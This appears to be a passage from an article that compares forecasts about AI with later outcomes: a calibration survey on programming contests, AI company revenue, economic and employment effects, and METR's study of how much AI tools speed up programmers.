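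In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, found a way to detect overconfidence before the outcomes are known. He asked readers of his website various questions about 2027, and for each they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how well an AI would do in a major programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them, so at least half the readers will be wrong, some because they expected too little progress and others because they expected too much.

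### Revenue, jobs and productivity

Forecasts that AI companies would grow slowly have done badly. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

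Forecasts that AI would change the whole economy slowly have done better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by 2026, and there has been none. High AI revenue is compatible with this, because $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American output. Use of AI is growing faster than people expected but is still limited. Gizmodo reports that experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

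In early 2025, METR tested forecasts of how much time AI tools would save programmers. It asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and allowed AI tools for a random half of the tasks. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, while economists predicted 39% and AI experts 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that they had been faster. The study was small, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools and thought they probably did save time, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI.

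The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025, people with a year of experience or less made up about 7% of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panel members blamed AI and others blamed the economy, and the median expert expected the share to stay about the same until 2040. In May 2025, Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Intelligibberish already calls this unlikely, but the five-year period does not end until May 2030.
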